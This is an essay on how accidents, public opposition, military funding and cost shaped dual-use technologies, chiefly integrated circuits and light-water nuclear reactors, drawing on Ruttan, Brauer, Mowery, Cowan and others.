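# How accidents, public opposition, military funding and cost shape technologies with both civilian and weapons uses

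## What are dual-use general-purpose technologies, and what forces act on them?

Most of the world's nuclear power stations run on light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Engineers first developed the design in earnest for a submarine. The US Navy settled on it in 1950, and *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) traces the civilian station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, directly to that decision. By the mid-1970s, American nuclear power looked ready for rapid growth. According to Ruttan, safety, health and environmental concerns then halted expansion by the end of the decade, though plants already under construction continued to open for years. The reactors had also become too expensive to compete.

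Integrated circuits, satellite navigation and biotechnology also have both civilian and military uses. General-purpose AI now does too. The term means AI models that can do many kinds of task, such as the large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each technology, one can ask how much accidents, public opposition, military programmes and cost affected how fast civilian use grew and which version civilians got.

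### Two definitions that overlap

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. MIT MIx's *Defining "Dual-Use"* traces the term to a set of nuclear materials that could go into either weapons or power stations after the Second World War. US export rules now apply it to any item with civilian applications and a potential use in war, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Investors apply it to start-ups that sell to both governments and companies. Taken literally, the definition includes even boots and lorries, so it excludes very little.

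The term "general-purpose" narrows the category. In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for a general-purpose technology. It spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving so that users get more for their money, and it leads the industries using it to invent new products and processes. An ordinary invention raises productivity while firms adopt it, and the effect fades once everyone has it. With a general-purpose technology, each improvement can set off another round of adoption and invention.

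Not all dual-use innovations are general-purpose technologies, although *Dual use inventions* (Caviggioli, De Marco and colleagues, 2022) suggests that dual-use innovations are a special case of such technologies. The microwave oven, for example, came out of military radar research, but its use is narrow. A general-purpose technology also doesn't need a military sponsor. Ruttan notes that the initial development of electric power took place entirely within the private sector.

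Integrated circuits fully meet both definitions. They are used in missiles and in the machinery of nearly every industry. *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), by the National Science Board, which oversees the main US science-funding agency, includes semiconductors and the Internet among its historical examples. Satellite navigation is plainly dual-use and very widespread, but it has a narrower function, supplying position and time. Biotechnology also has military uses, and Ruttan expected it to produce the most important general-purpose technologies of the early twenty-first century. However, the commercial products he describes are in pharmaceuticals and agriculture, so the case for calling biotechnology general-purpose rests more on its expected uses than on its record.

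Ruttan counts nuclear power among six general-purpose technologies, but this is disputed. In *Review article*, a mostly hostile reply to Ruttan's book, Brauer (2007) doubts that it belongs there because it supplied only 20% of US electricity in 2004 and 8% of all the energy the country used. Brauer has the stronger case, also because a factory that switches from coal-fired to nuclear electricity can do nothing new with it. Ruttan himself remarks that the utilities saw a reactor as just another way to boil water. Nuclear history is therefore a limited guide to broader technologies, which are harder to replace. A country can burn other fuels if it gives up reactors, but it would lose most of modern industry without integrated circuits.

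Early evidence suggests that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is a general-purpose technology. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds "suggestive evidence" that it meets the three criteria, and the OECD working paper *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* reaches a similar conclusion. The evidence of improvement is strong. Baily and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. Invention has begun in the industries that use generative AI, and programming agents are the clearest example. Pervasiveness is harder to judge. A US Census Bureau survey found about 17% of firms using AI of any kind in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. Most of the gap probably arises because the Census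 sample represents American firms, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey's leans heavily towards large corporations.

### Pace and direction

Pace is how fast a technology's performance, output or adoption grows. Direction is which of several possible designs firms develop and sell. In arguments about military funding, one person is often talking about pace and the other about direction. Ruttan and Brauer differ in this way on aircraft.

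Ruttan argues that commercial jets would have come much more slowly without military support. In the late 1940s, Boeing's engineers were considering a commercial jet, but it seemed doubtful that early sales could justify the development cost. An Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers in flight solved the financing problem for what became the Boeing 707.

Brauer replies mainly that military funding can change a technology's direction as well as its speed. By 1914 a German commercial airline had carried some 40,000 passengers in airships. Airships then did badly in the First World War because they were easy targets for searchlights and guns, a weakness that didn't matter to civilian passengers. Brauer suggests that the aeroplane may be a second-best technology that survived because of war. The example is weak, since airships also had problems in civilian use, and the burning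 of the *Hindenburg* in 1937 ended their use as passenger craft. Brauer's general point still holds, though, and anyone who measures only the speed of development will count a change of direction as progress.

The effect of funding also depends on whether it pays for research or for procurement, the purchase of finished products. American aviation received both. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government research body, tested and improved every American aeroplane that flew in the Second World War, while the tanker contract was an order for aircraft. Research funding adds knowledge that other firms may be able to use, whereas procurement increases a manufacturer's output. Unit cost falls as cumulative output grows, a pattern called the learning curve. Solar panels are a familiar civilian example, becoming cheaper with each doubling of the number ever made.

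A learning curve also favors whichever design starts first, so the pace of development affects its direction. Lock-in is the persistence of a design because its head start makes it cheaper or safer to choose than a rival that might have become better. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, gives the example of the light-water reactor, which dominates the market largely because it was adopted early, despite its reputation as inferior to other types. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors had looked more likely to succeed in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Nobody can be sure how good a rival design would have been, because it never got the same years of development.

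Public research spending can cause private research spending to rise, which economists call crowding in, or to fall, which they call crowding out. For example, crowding in occurs when a firm with a defence contract puts more of its own money into research. Caviggioli and colleagues cite work that finds this effect among government contractors. Brauer suspects crowding out in computer networking, where the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, drew in researchers who might otherwise have built civilian networks.

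Finished technologies also move between the military and civilian sectors. A spin-off is a military technology that passes into civilian use, such as the microwave oven. A spin-on is a civilian technology that the military adopts, such as the standard shipping container, which army logistics took from commercial freight. Baldwin (2024) argues in *Critical Dual-Use Technologies*, a report to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, that the defence industry long produced spin-offs but that spin-ons are now increasingly common. When civilians buy a technology first, they pay much of its development cost, and the volume of their purchases lowers the price for the armed forces.

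### Four forces, and how they act on one another

An incident is an event in which a technology causes harm or escapes its operators' control, even if little damage results. Backlash is organised or electoral opposition, not private unease. In 1978, for example, Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear station at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. The other two forces are military programmes, which bring money, orders and secrecy, and cost, which for civilian buyers means cost relative to the next best alternative.

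The effects of these forces are hard to separate because the forces interact. After an accident, the regulator responds with new rules, which add equipment, inspections and months of construction, and so raise costs even for plants that never had an accident. The technology's decline can then be attributed to cost or to the accident, depending on whether one reads the financial accounts or the newspapers. Ruttan attributes the American nuclear slowdown to safety, health and environmental concerns in one sentence and to engineering and cost in the next, and gives no way to tell how much each contributed. A slowdown also reinforces itself, because fewer orders mean less learning, which keeps costs high.

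A military buyer can break that loop by paying costs that civilian buyers would refuse, as the Air Force did for Boeing. A government can also support a civilian industry for military reasons without placing an order. Cox et al. (2016) argue that British support for civil nuclear power can't be explained without the government's wish to keep the ability to build nuclear submarines. If they are right, a civilian industry can survive after it stops making commercial sense because the armed forces need its skills. But they also say that writing on British energy policy does not document this motive at all, which makes their claim hard to check.

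Military programmes also hide accidents. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, and the Soviet government did not officially admit it until 1989. Hidden accidents lead to no public backlash or new rules, so in the short run secrecy keeps development from slowing. But it also prevents civilian operators from learning from the accidents, and it may make the reaction worse when the public finds out.

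Opposition to a weapon can spread to civilian uses of the same technology. People who objected to nuclear weapons had some reason to distrust nuclear power, because the two shared materials and, in the United States, a government agency. From 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission developed, promoted and regulated nuclear technology for both purposes. But opposition doesn't always spread this way. Armies have also studied biological weapons, yet few patients refuse insulin made by engineered bacteria for that reason.

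*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that lock-in kept engineers from developing a safer type of reactor even after severe accidents, because the industry had invested so much in light-water reactors. If so, an accident can make the existing design more expensive without making a different one more likely.

### Few cases, and the need for comparison

Explanations based on any of these paths are much easier to propose than to confirm, partly because there are few technologies to test them on. Ruttan lists six, and they are not independent cases, because computers, semiconductors and the Internet grew out of one another and drew on the same Cold War budgets.

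Ruttan's choice of cases is a bigger problem. All six technologies received military money and, by his account, succeeded. But the Pentagon paid for a great deal of American research in those decades, so it would still have funded many of the successes even if its money had made no difference. Judging the effect of military money also requires looking at failures that had it and successes that didn't. Brauer gives some examples of each. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-shield programme of the 1980s, received large sums and had yielded no general-purpose technology, as Ruttan acknowledges, while container shipping and pharmaceuticals had civilian beginnings and changed whole economies. Ruttan's own paper adds biotechnology, whose research base was funded for more than three decades almost entirely by private foundations and civilian agencies. Military money is therefore not enough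 to produce a general-purpose technology and not always necessary, but these cases don't show how much it helps.

Researchers can test a suspected cause with a comparison group, a set of cases that resemble the ones under study in every respect except that cause. The group's outcome stands in for what would have happened without it. To find out whether an accident raised the cost of reactors, for example, one could compare them with coal-fired stations that the same companies built in the same years. Wages, steel prices and interest rates would be the same for both, but the new nuclear rules would apply only to the reactors. If reactor costs rose while coal costs stayed flat, the accident would be a credible cause, whereas inflation would be a more likely explanation if both rose together. The comparison is less reliable when the groups differ in other ways. New pollution rules for coal in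 those same years, for instance, would raise the cost of coal stations and hide part of the accident's effect.

Matches of this kind are rare for whole technologies. Brauer's comparison of the first American satellite launches comes close. The Army's Jupiter-C rocket, which was developed from missiles, put a satellite into orbit on 31 January 1958. Vanguard, which was developed from rockets for studying the weather, did so on 17 March. The gap of only six weeks suggests that missile work was not indispensable to reaching space. But the comparison covers just one rocket of each kind, and a naval laboratory ran Vanguard during a race with the Soviet Union.

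Ruttan and Brauer also compare military funding with different alternatives. Ruttan thinks that without it the Internet might have come a decade or more later. Brauer asks what would have happened if the same money had gone to the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that later took over part of the network research anyway. Testing whether military funding in particular matters requires a comparison with civilian public funding, because a comparison with no public funding tests only whether government funding matters.

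Researchers can get larger samples by studying individual plants, firms or patents instead of whole technologies. Caviggioli and colleagues studied military patents filed between 2002 and 2012, counting an invention as dual-use if a later civilian patent cited it. Inventions with a broader technical scope were more likely to cross over. The field that includes weapons and ammunition had among the lowest crossover rates and the longest delays, and the overall rate fell during the period. These findings are firmer than those from a handful of case histories, although the most sensitive inventions never appear in public patent records. The study can show which kinds of military invention civilians pick up. But because the sample contains only military inventions, with no matched civilian-funded group, it can't show what civilians would have had anyway.

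## How does military money change the pace of civilian development?

Armed forces can speed up a civilian technology by paying for research or by buying a new product while it is still too expensive for most other customers. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors and their connections on one small piece of silicon, are a good case for separating the effects of the two, because the Pentagon's research money and orders went largely to different firms.

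### Paying for research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, describe three ways that military research money can crowd in civilian work. A research contract may pay for a laboratory, which can make a civilian project worth doing even if that project could never have justified building the laboratory itself. The results may also help other firms in the same industry, and the money may help a firm that can't borrow enough. They add that crowding out may occur if a country has a limited number of specialised engineers, because the government's project then takes them away from private ones.

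In the 1950s the American armed forces spent heavily on smaller and more reliable electronics. The B-58 bomber carried twelve times as many active components, such as vacuum tubes and transistors, as the B-17 of the Second World War, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, a mid-1960s report by Air Force Systems Command. Every component and every joint between components could fail. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, cites a 1952 study in which tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily.

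Each military service funded its own solution. The Navy spent about $5 million between 1950 and 1953 on Tinkertoy, an automated way of assembling circuits from stacked modules. It worked, but by the time the project finished, new methods of making transistors had overtaken it. The Army spent $26 million, mostly at the electronics company RCA, on a successor called the Micromodule. The Air Force pursued "molecular electronics", in which a single block of material would do the job of a whole circuit, with no part of the block corresponding to a particular component.

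None of these programmes produced the integrated circuit. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding, and the following year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to mass-produce them. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to develop the idea. Air Force Systems Command nevertheless credits the "birth and explosive growth" of integrated circuits to Pentagon policy, its own management and the response of industry. It had an obvious interest in claiming credit, and the record contradicts its account of the birth. Slomovic quotes a 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) which found that hardly any major semiconductor innovation had come directly from a defence-sponsored project.

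The research money also went mostly to less successful firms. Mowery reports in *Federal policy and the development of semiconductors, computer hardware, and computer software* that new semiconductor firms, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, received only 22% of federal research contracts in 1959 but made 63% of the industry's sales.

Still, the money had some effect. Kilby had no government grant, but he knew what the armed forces wanted, partly because three services were spending so much to get it. Some of the money also paid for firms to learn how to manufacture transistors. By 1953 the Defense Department was funding pilot production lines at five companies, and in 1956 the Army's Signal Corps committed another $14 million to improving transistor production. These contracts probably helped civilian buyers more than the miniaturisation programmes did, since a firm could use better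 production methods for any customer.

### Buying early

The first integrated circuits were slow and cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, so makers of office computers had little reason to switch. IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, decided against using integrated circuits in its new System/360 computers.

In a missile, savings in weight and power could justify a high price for components. In 1961 Texas Instruments built a demonstration computer for the Air Force in which 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 transistors and other components, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*. Brock, in *An Existential Entrepreneur*, describes the American military of this period as a "growing, price-insensitive customer". Slomovic reports that it paid about twice as much per semiconductor device as private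 customers did in the later 1950s, although part of the difference must reflect the higher quality it demanded.

Two programmes took integrated circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that it would use them in the Apollo guidance computer, which navigated the spacecraft to the Moon. Soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear-armed intercontinental missile. Apollo is the more famous customer, but its orders were modest. It bought 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum, or $4 million to $6 million in total, while the government as a whole bought $111 million worth from 1962 to 1965. Apollo was a large customer only at first, and by 1965 Minuteman II had overtaken it. Apollo's greater contribution may have been to show other engineers that NASA was willing to rely on the new parts for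 a Moon landing.

Orders on this scale lower costs because manufacturers learn from production. They make hundreds of identical circuits on each silicon wafer, and many are faulty. In typical figures from the 1970s that Slomovic reproduces, about 9% of the circuits of a new product survived every stage, compared with 26% for a mature one. Processing a wafer costs about the same in both cases, so this improvement alone would cut the wafer cost of each working circuit by about two-thirds. As the price falls, civilian customers start to buy, and their orders lower it further.

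The prospect of government orders can lead companies to invest in a product before any orders are placed. Mowery compares the prospect of military contracts for integrated circuits to a prize, which led Texas Instruments to invest its own funds in a product that met military requirements. When IBM was deciding in the 1950s whether to put its 650 computer into full development, it forecast sales of 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government. The expected government sales helped settle the decision, and IBM eventually sold 1,800 machines.

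### How much the early orders lowered the price

The economist John Tilton compiled the sales figures in the table below, which Slomovic reproduces. His government total includes the Defense Department, NASA and several other agencies, and he estimated the government figures up to 1964. The last two columns are rough calculations.

| Year | All sales ($ million) | Government purchases ($ million) | Government share | Estimated average price | Estimated cumulative output (million circuits) |
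|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | $31 | 0.1 |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | $20 | 0.9 |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | $13 | 4 |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | $8.50 | 13 |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | $5.50 | 40 |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | $3.60 | 103 |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | $2.35 | 236 |

The prices come from a chart in Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965), which projected that the average price of a circuit would fall from $20 in 1963 to $1 in 1970. The table assumes the price fell by the same percentage every year. Dividing each year's sales by that year's average price gives the number of circuits sold. On these figures, cumulative output doubled eight times between the end of 1963 and the end of 1968, while the price fell from $20 to $2.35, or by 23 to 24% for each doubling.

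A magazine's forecast is weak evidence for actual prices, but starting instead from $30, the most that NASA paid for the Apollo circuits, changes the result only to 25%. Tilton's own estimate, which Mowery cites, is that production costs of early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30% with each doubling, so the calculation is at least roughly right.

It also allows a guess at how much the government's orders mattered. If the government had bought no circuits and everyone else had bought exactly as many as they did, manufacturers would have made only an eighth as many by the end of 1964. That is three doublings fewer, and the price would have been a little more than twice as high. At the rate prices were falling, that is a delay of about two years. By the end of 1968, civilian purchases had grown so much that the price would have been only about a quarter higher and the delay about six months.

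The real delay could have been much longer, because civilians would have bought fewer circuits at twice the price, and some might have waited for years. But the government probably paid more than the average price, so it received fewer circuits than the calculation assumes, and some of the fall in price must have come from inventions that would have arrived anyway. I would not put much weight on the two-year estimate, but it is credible that government orders made the most difference in the first few years, when there was hardly any other demand.

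Non-government sales of integrated circuits rose from about $1 million in 1963 to $197 million in 1968. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, the start-up Scientific Data Systems shipped the first commercial computer to use integrated circuits in 1964, while IBM waited until 1969.

The early buyer can also be a civilian agency. NASA's orders for circuits helped manufacturers learn in the same way as the Air Force's did. Manufacturers needed a customer with a hard technical problem and enough money to pay a high price. In the early 1960s the American government had two such customers in NASA and the Air Force, and both were funded because of the Cold War.

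Military money did less for the semiconductor industry in Europe, even though Europeans had the idea early. In 1952, six years before Kilby's demonstration, G. W. A. Dummer of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment proposed building electronic equipment in a solid block with no connecting wires. Mowery gives several reasons why military money had less effect in Europe. European governments spent less and put more of it into research than into development. Their defence ministries also bought mainly from established suppliers, whereas the Pentagon was willing to order from newcomers. The Pentagon also made each supplier share its design with a second manufacturer so that a weapon would not depend on one factory, and this spread knowledge through the industry. A 1956 antitrust settlement spread it further by making the telephone company AT&T license its semiconductor patents cheaply, so not all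 of the American lead came from military money.

### The average effect of defence research

Integrated circuits may be an unusually favourable case. To estimate the average effect of defence research, Moretti and colleagues used data on 26 industries in OECD countries, most of them rich, over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. They tested whether private research spending rises in the year after government research funding rises.

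A simple comparison would be misleading because governments may fund industries that are already about to grow, or industries in trouble, and the money would then be credited with or blamed for results it didn't cause. The study therefore uses an instrumental variable, a source of change in government funding that is unrelated to how well the industry is doing. This variable is the defence research money each industry would be expected to receive, given the national defence research budget and the industry's fixed share of it.

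After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American spending on defence research rose sharply. Aerospace always depends heavily on this money and textiles hardly at all, so aerospace received much more of the increase, whatever new ideas either industry had that year. The attacks also hurt aircraft makers in many countries at once by keeping passengers at home. Comparing each industry with the same industry in other countries should therefore remove most of this effect from the estimate.

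In the version of their paper published in 2025, Moretti and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase in government-funded research raises privately funded research by 5 to 6%, an effect known as crowding in. The working paper estimates that $3.0 billion of defence research in American aerospace in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of additional private research, or 64 cents for every public dollar. The effect also crosses borders, so more government-funded research in the American chemical industry raises private research in the German one. The estimate that American firms spend $85 billion more on research than they would if there were no defence research is less certain, because it applies a relationship found in ordinary budget changes to a situation very unlike those in the data.

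The gains in productivity are smaller. When defence research in an industry rises by one percentage point of the industry's value added, annual productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital can't explain) rises from about 0.98% to 1.06%. American defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, which added an estimated 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The paper calls the effect "significant but not overwhelming". Estimates for French firms also suggest a positive effect, but those using the instrumental variable are too imprecise to add much evidence.

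Moretti and colleagues caution that they did not compare defence research with other kinds of public research, so their estimate can't answer Brauer's question of whether a civilian agency would have done as well with the same money. The headline figures also don't measure the effect of early purchases. Defence ministries tend to buy more equipment in the same years that they fund more research, so some of the additional private spending may be a response to expected orders. And an average over dozens of industries can't rule out that a few military projects had enormous effects while most had none.

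*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) examines the longer-run effects of a much larger funding shock. During the Second World War, a federal agency called the Office of Scientific Research and Development organised much of America's research, including its work on radar. The study compares places and technical fields that received a lot of the agency's contract money with others that received little. The places that received more had more patents, high-technology firms and jobs until at least the 1970s, although the agency closed soon after the war. Gross and Sampat attribute this largely to clustering, in which firms and engineers move to where others already are. But many of the same places also won defence contracts during the Cold War, which makes it harder to attribute these gains to the wartime money alone.

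### Was the military money necessary?

Ruttan's larger claim is that several general-purpose technologies needed war-related spending, at least to arrive when they did. This is partly right for semiconductors. AT&T's Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 because the company wanted better telephone equipment, and Slomovic found no evidence that military demand played a significant part. Texas Instruments itself paid for Kilby's work on the integrated circuit, although it apparently had military customers in mind. Both inventions would probably have come without a defence budget, though the integrated circuit perhaps somewhat later. Military spending seems to have mattered more in making integrated circuits cheap, since IBM's decision suggests that civilian buyers would have waited. I think Ruttan's case is strongest here, as a claim about years of delay rather than about whether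 the technology would exist.

His critics reply that military projects also hold civilian industry back. Their first complaint is that these projects use up scarce engineers. This was surely true in some years, but the projects also trained people who may have been worth more to civilian industry ten years later. In the 1950s the Air Force needed a huge amount of software for SAGE, a computer network for air defence, when universities barely taught programming. The company that wrote it had to keep to Air Force pay scales and encouraged its programmers to move on. One programmer later remarked that a large data-processing job in the 1970s would quite likely include at least one SAGE veteran. Mowery credits the project with laying the foundations of the American software industry.

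Secrecy is a more serious worry, because a civilian firm can't build on results it never sees. Bell Laboratories feared this in 1948, and showed the transistor to the military only shortly before the public announcement, partly to find out whether the services would insist on classifying it. They didn't, and in the early 1950s they paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings of a transistor symposium. They were similarly open about early computers, unlike the British and Soviet armed forces. The American military had its own reason to share, since it wanted a large industry to draw on. A more secretive military could have spent the same money with much less benefit to civilians.

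Critics also object that the armed forces ask for things civilians don't need. Military chips must work in extreme heat and under radiation, and the supplier must be able to keep making the same chip for as long as the weapon is in service. These demands did little harm early on, because there were few civilian customers to neglect and some of the demands, such as reliability, were useful to everyone. Slomovic notes that firms sometimes sold a military device directly to civilians but more often applied what they had learned to a new product. The cost of meeting military specifications became more of a problem once there was a large civilian market to serve instead.

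### From spin-off to spin-on

Mowery finds that federal research money and purchases had their strongest direct influence in the early years of semiconductors and computers, when the government supplied most of the funding and defence was the main customer. The government's share of integrated-circuit sales fell from 100% in 1962 to 10% in 1978, mainly because other customers were buying much more. Government spending on circuits rose every year from 1962 to 1968, even as its share of the market dropped by nearly two-thirds.

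A small customer has little influence over what a manufacturer designs. By the 1970s the largest buyers of semiconductors made computers, industrial equipment and consumer goods, and semiconductor firms put their best efforts into products for these buyers. Intel, for instance, developed the first microprocessor for a Japanese company that made desk calculators.

The pace of chip development also suited civilian products better than weapons. A new generation of chips appeared every two or three years, but a weapon took much longer to develop and then stayed in service for decades. Chips that met military specifications therefore often performed worse than commercial ones, although they could survive harsher conditions. By the late 1970s some large defence contractors were so frustrated with the chips they could get that they set up their own design and production facilities.

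In 1980 the Pentagon tried to regain its lead by funding the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme. The programme was planned to take six years and cost a little over $200 million, but it took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery says that it failed to meet its objectives. Writing in 1988, while the programme was still running, Slomovic reported that the first generation of chips worked and had met its technical goals. But only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them, because managers of other weapons programmes didn't want to risk using an untried and expensive part. The two accounts are compatible, since the programme could develop a fast chip and still fail to get it into weapons.

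The programme also shows what the critics feared. To keep the technology from the Soviet Union, the Defense Department restricted its use in commercial products. The contractors had put in about $300 million of their own and some of their best designers, and they worried that Japanese competitors would get ahead while their own results were confined to military work. In economic statistics that $300 million looks like crowding in, but it is much less clear that civilian customers gained anything from it, because the same designers might otherwise have worked on commercial chips. Intel had refused to take part from the start, and by 1988 it was about to release a processor with more than a million transistors.

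From 1987 the Pentagon paid to strengthen the civilian chip industry, on which its weapons had come to depend. It provided half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of leading American chip makers, on the grounds that defence orders alone could no longer sustain the industry. The money went into manufacturing methods for civilian products, many of which also had military uses. American chip makers regained some of the market from Japanese rivals in the early 1990s, but Japanese firms were then losing ground for other reasons, and economists still disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed.

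## How does military demand decide which design civilians get?

The Air Force's early orders for integrated circuits lowered the price of a product that computer makers also wanted. With nuclear reactors, military and civilian buyers needed different things. A navy will pay a very high price for a reactor that fits inside a submarine's narrow hull, while a power station's owner has plenty of room and cares mainly about the cost of the electricity. Yet most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which descend from the submarine design. The World Nuclear Association's *Global Nuclear Industry Performance* counts 373 of them among the world's 440 operable reactors at the end of 2024. Cowan attributes light water's head start largely to the US Navy.

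### Three ways to build a reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms and keep the reaction going. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain this chain reaction, and slow neutrons split it much more readily than fast ones. Most reactors therefore need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons. They also need a coolant, a fluid that carries away the heat. The three main designs of the 1950s differed in their moderator and coolant.

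| Design | Coolant | Moderator | Early fuel | Main early developers | Operable at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States | 373 |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada | 46 |
| Gas-graphite | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural uranium | Britain, France | 8 |

Ordinary water can both cool a reactor and slow its neutrons in a small space, which suits a submarine. But it absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel has to contain a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Enrichment, the process that raises this share, needs large and expensive plants, and in the early 1950s the United States had a near monopoly on the technology because of its bomb programme. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and graphite both absorb far fewer neutrons, so reactors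 that use either one to slow neutrons can run on natural uranium. But heavy water is expensive to produce, and a graphite core takes up a lot of room.

### From the submarine to Shippingport

Hyman Rickover, the engineer who ran the Navy's reactor programme, wanted a reactor that would work reliably in a combat ship. By 1949 he had narrowed the choice to two types, according to the official history *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990). Westinghouse worked on a pressurised-water reactor, a kind of light-water reactor in which high pressure keeps the water from boiling, and General Electric worked on one cooled by liquid sodium. Cowan notes that Rickover decided before other studies were complete.

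The pressurised-water prototype first produced useful power in May 1953, and the following month it ran long enough to have driven a submarine across the Atlantic. The sodium reactor went into the submarine *Seawolf*, where it had persistent trouble with its steam-heating equipment, and after a few years the Navy replaced it with pressurised water. The Soviet navy also concentrated on pressurised water, independently, as Di Nucci points out in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications* (2019). Rickover's choice was therefore probably sound for submarines, and not just personal taste.

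It was much less clear which design would suit a power station. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 made the question harder to study, because the United States responded by producing more weapons, which took almost all the available uranium. Rivalry with the Soviet Union also made building a civilian station quickly a matter of prestige. In early 1953 the new Eisenhower administration cancelled a reactor for an aircraft carrier to save money, but the president was willing to revive the project as a power station because he wanted the United States to build the world's first large one. Rickover would have preferred the carrier reactor but, according to Cowan, proposed the power station as a fallback that would still provide useful information for a later carrier reactor.

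Staff in the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division objected that pressurised water used too much scarce uranium-235 for civilian purposes, that the plant would be too small to matter economically, and that building it for prestige could distort the development of the technology. The Commission nevertheless gave Rickover the job on 16 June 1953 and reaffirmed the decision on 9 July. He had already had the project for six months when Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, although Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, presents Shippingport as the fastest way to act on that speech.

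Shippingport reached its full power of 60 megawatts in December 1957. By then, a small Soviet station had been producing electricity for three years and Britain's Calder Hall for more than a year. The United States could claim to be first only by excluding the Soviet plant as too small and the British one because it also made plutonium for bombs.

Shippingport differed from a submarine reactor in its core. Its designers surrounded a small amount of highly enriched fuel with a "blanket" of natural uranium, which they expected to supply perhaps half of the power. They first planned to make the blanket from uranium alloys, but tests in 1954 showed that hot water would corrode them. Duncan describes how Rickover switched to uranium dioxide the following April, although his laboratory had done much less work on it. Uranium dioxide resists corrosion because its uranium has already reacted with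 oxygen. The new fuel lasted so well that the civilian industry widely adopted it.

Some of light water's early lead therefore came from a public project to build a power station, although a naval team ran it. The same effort might have solved comparable problems in another design. The Navy's way of working also did not transfer easily. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, toured Rickover's sites in 1958 and admired the work, but thought the methods too elaborate and expensive for a commercial industry to adopt.

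### How light water reached the market

In 1958 the United States agreed to a joint reactor programme with Euratom, the atomic energy community of six western European countries. France had hoped Euratom would spread the French gas-graphite design. But the programme accepted only reactor types that were already at an advanced stage of development in the United States, which in practice favoured light-water reactors.

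Buyers could get cheap loans from the US Export-Import Bank and pay later for their enriched uranium, and the United States guaranteed how much energy the fuel would yield. The American government also subsidised enrichment, in plants it had built for weapons. A European utility that chose natural uranium would have received none of these benefits.

The programme led to the sale of only three power stations, so it can't have added much operating experience. Di Nucci still considers it very important because European manufacturers learned to build light-water reactors through its licences and joint ventures. The French company Framatome, for instance, took a licence from Westinghouse in 1958.

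Westinghouse and General Electric had learned the reactor business through naval contracts. General Electric's sodium reactor had failed, but the programme gave the company enough experience to sell light-water reactors to utilities. In 1963 it announced a station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, and promised electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965, some under fixed-price contracts that left the risk of cost overruns with the manufacturers.

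Orders on each side of the Atlantic then encouraged orders on the other. Cowan argues that American utilities gained confidence in light water reactors when Europeans were willing to give up their own design, and that Europeans took the rush of American orders as evidence of a breakthrough.

### Why a head start can be enough

Cowan's explanation draws on the economist Brian Arthur's model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). In the model, buyers choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Each buyer takes whichever is worth more at the time and doesn't consider how the choice will affect later buyers.

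Suppose a light-water reactor, design A, is worth 8 to a power company and a rival, design B, is worth 10. These numbers are the value of the electricity minus the cost of producing it. Each purchase of a design adds 1 to its worth for the next buyer, because producers learn from experience. If power companies were the only customers, the first would choose B, raising its worth to 11, and nobody would ever choose A. If a navy that needs a compact reactor has already bought four of design A, however, A is worth 12. The first power company then chooses A, which raises its worth to 13, and every later company also chooses A. No power company buys B, even though it would be worth 2 more than A if both had been used equally.

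No buyer in this example makes a mistake. Arthur thinks that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology for good reasons, and by the time conditions change, it is too well established to displace. The switch from naval to civilian customers fits this pattern well.

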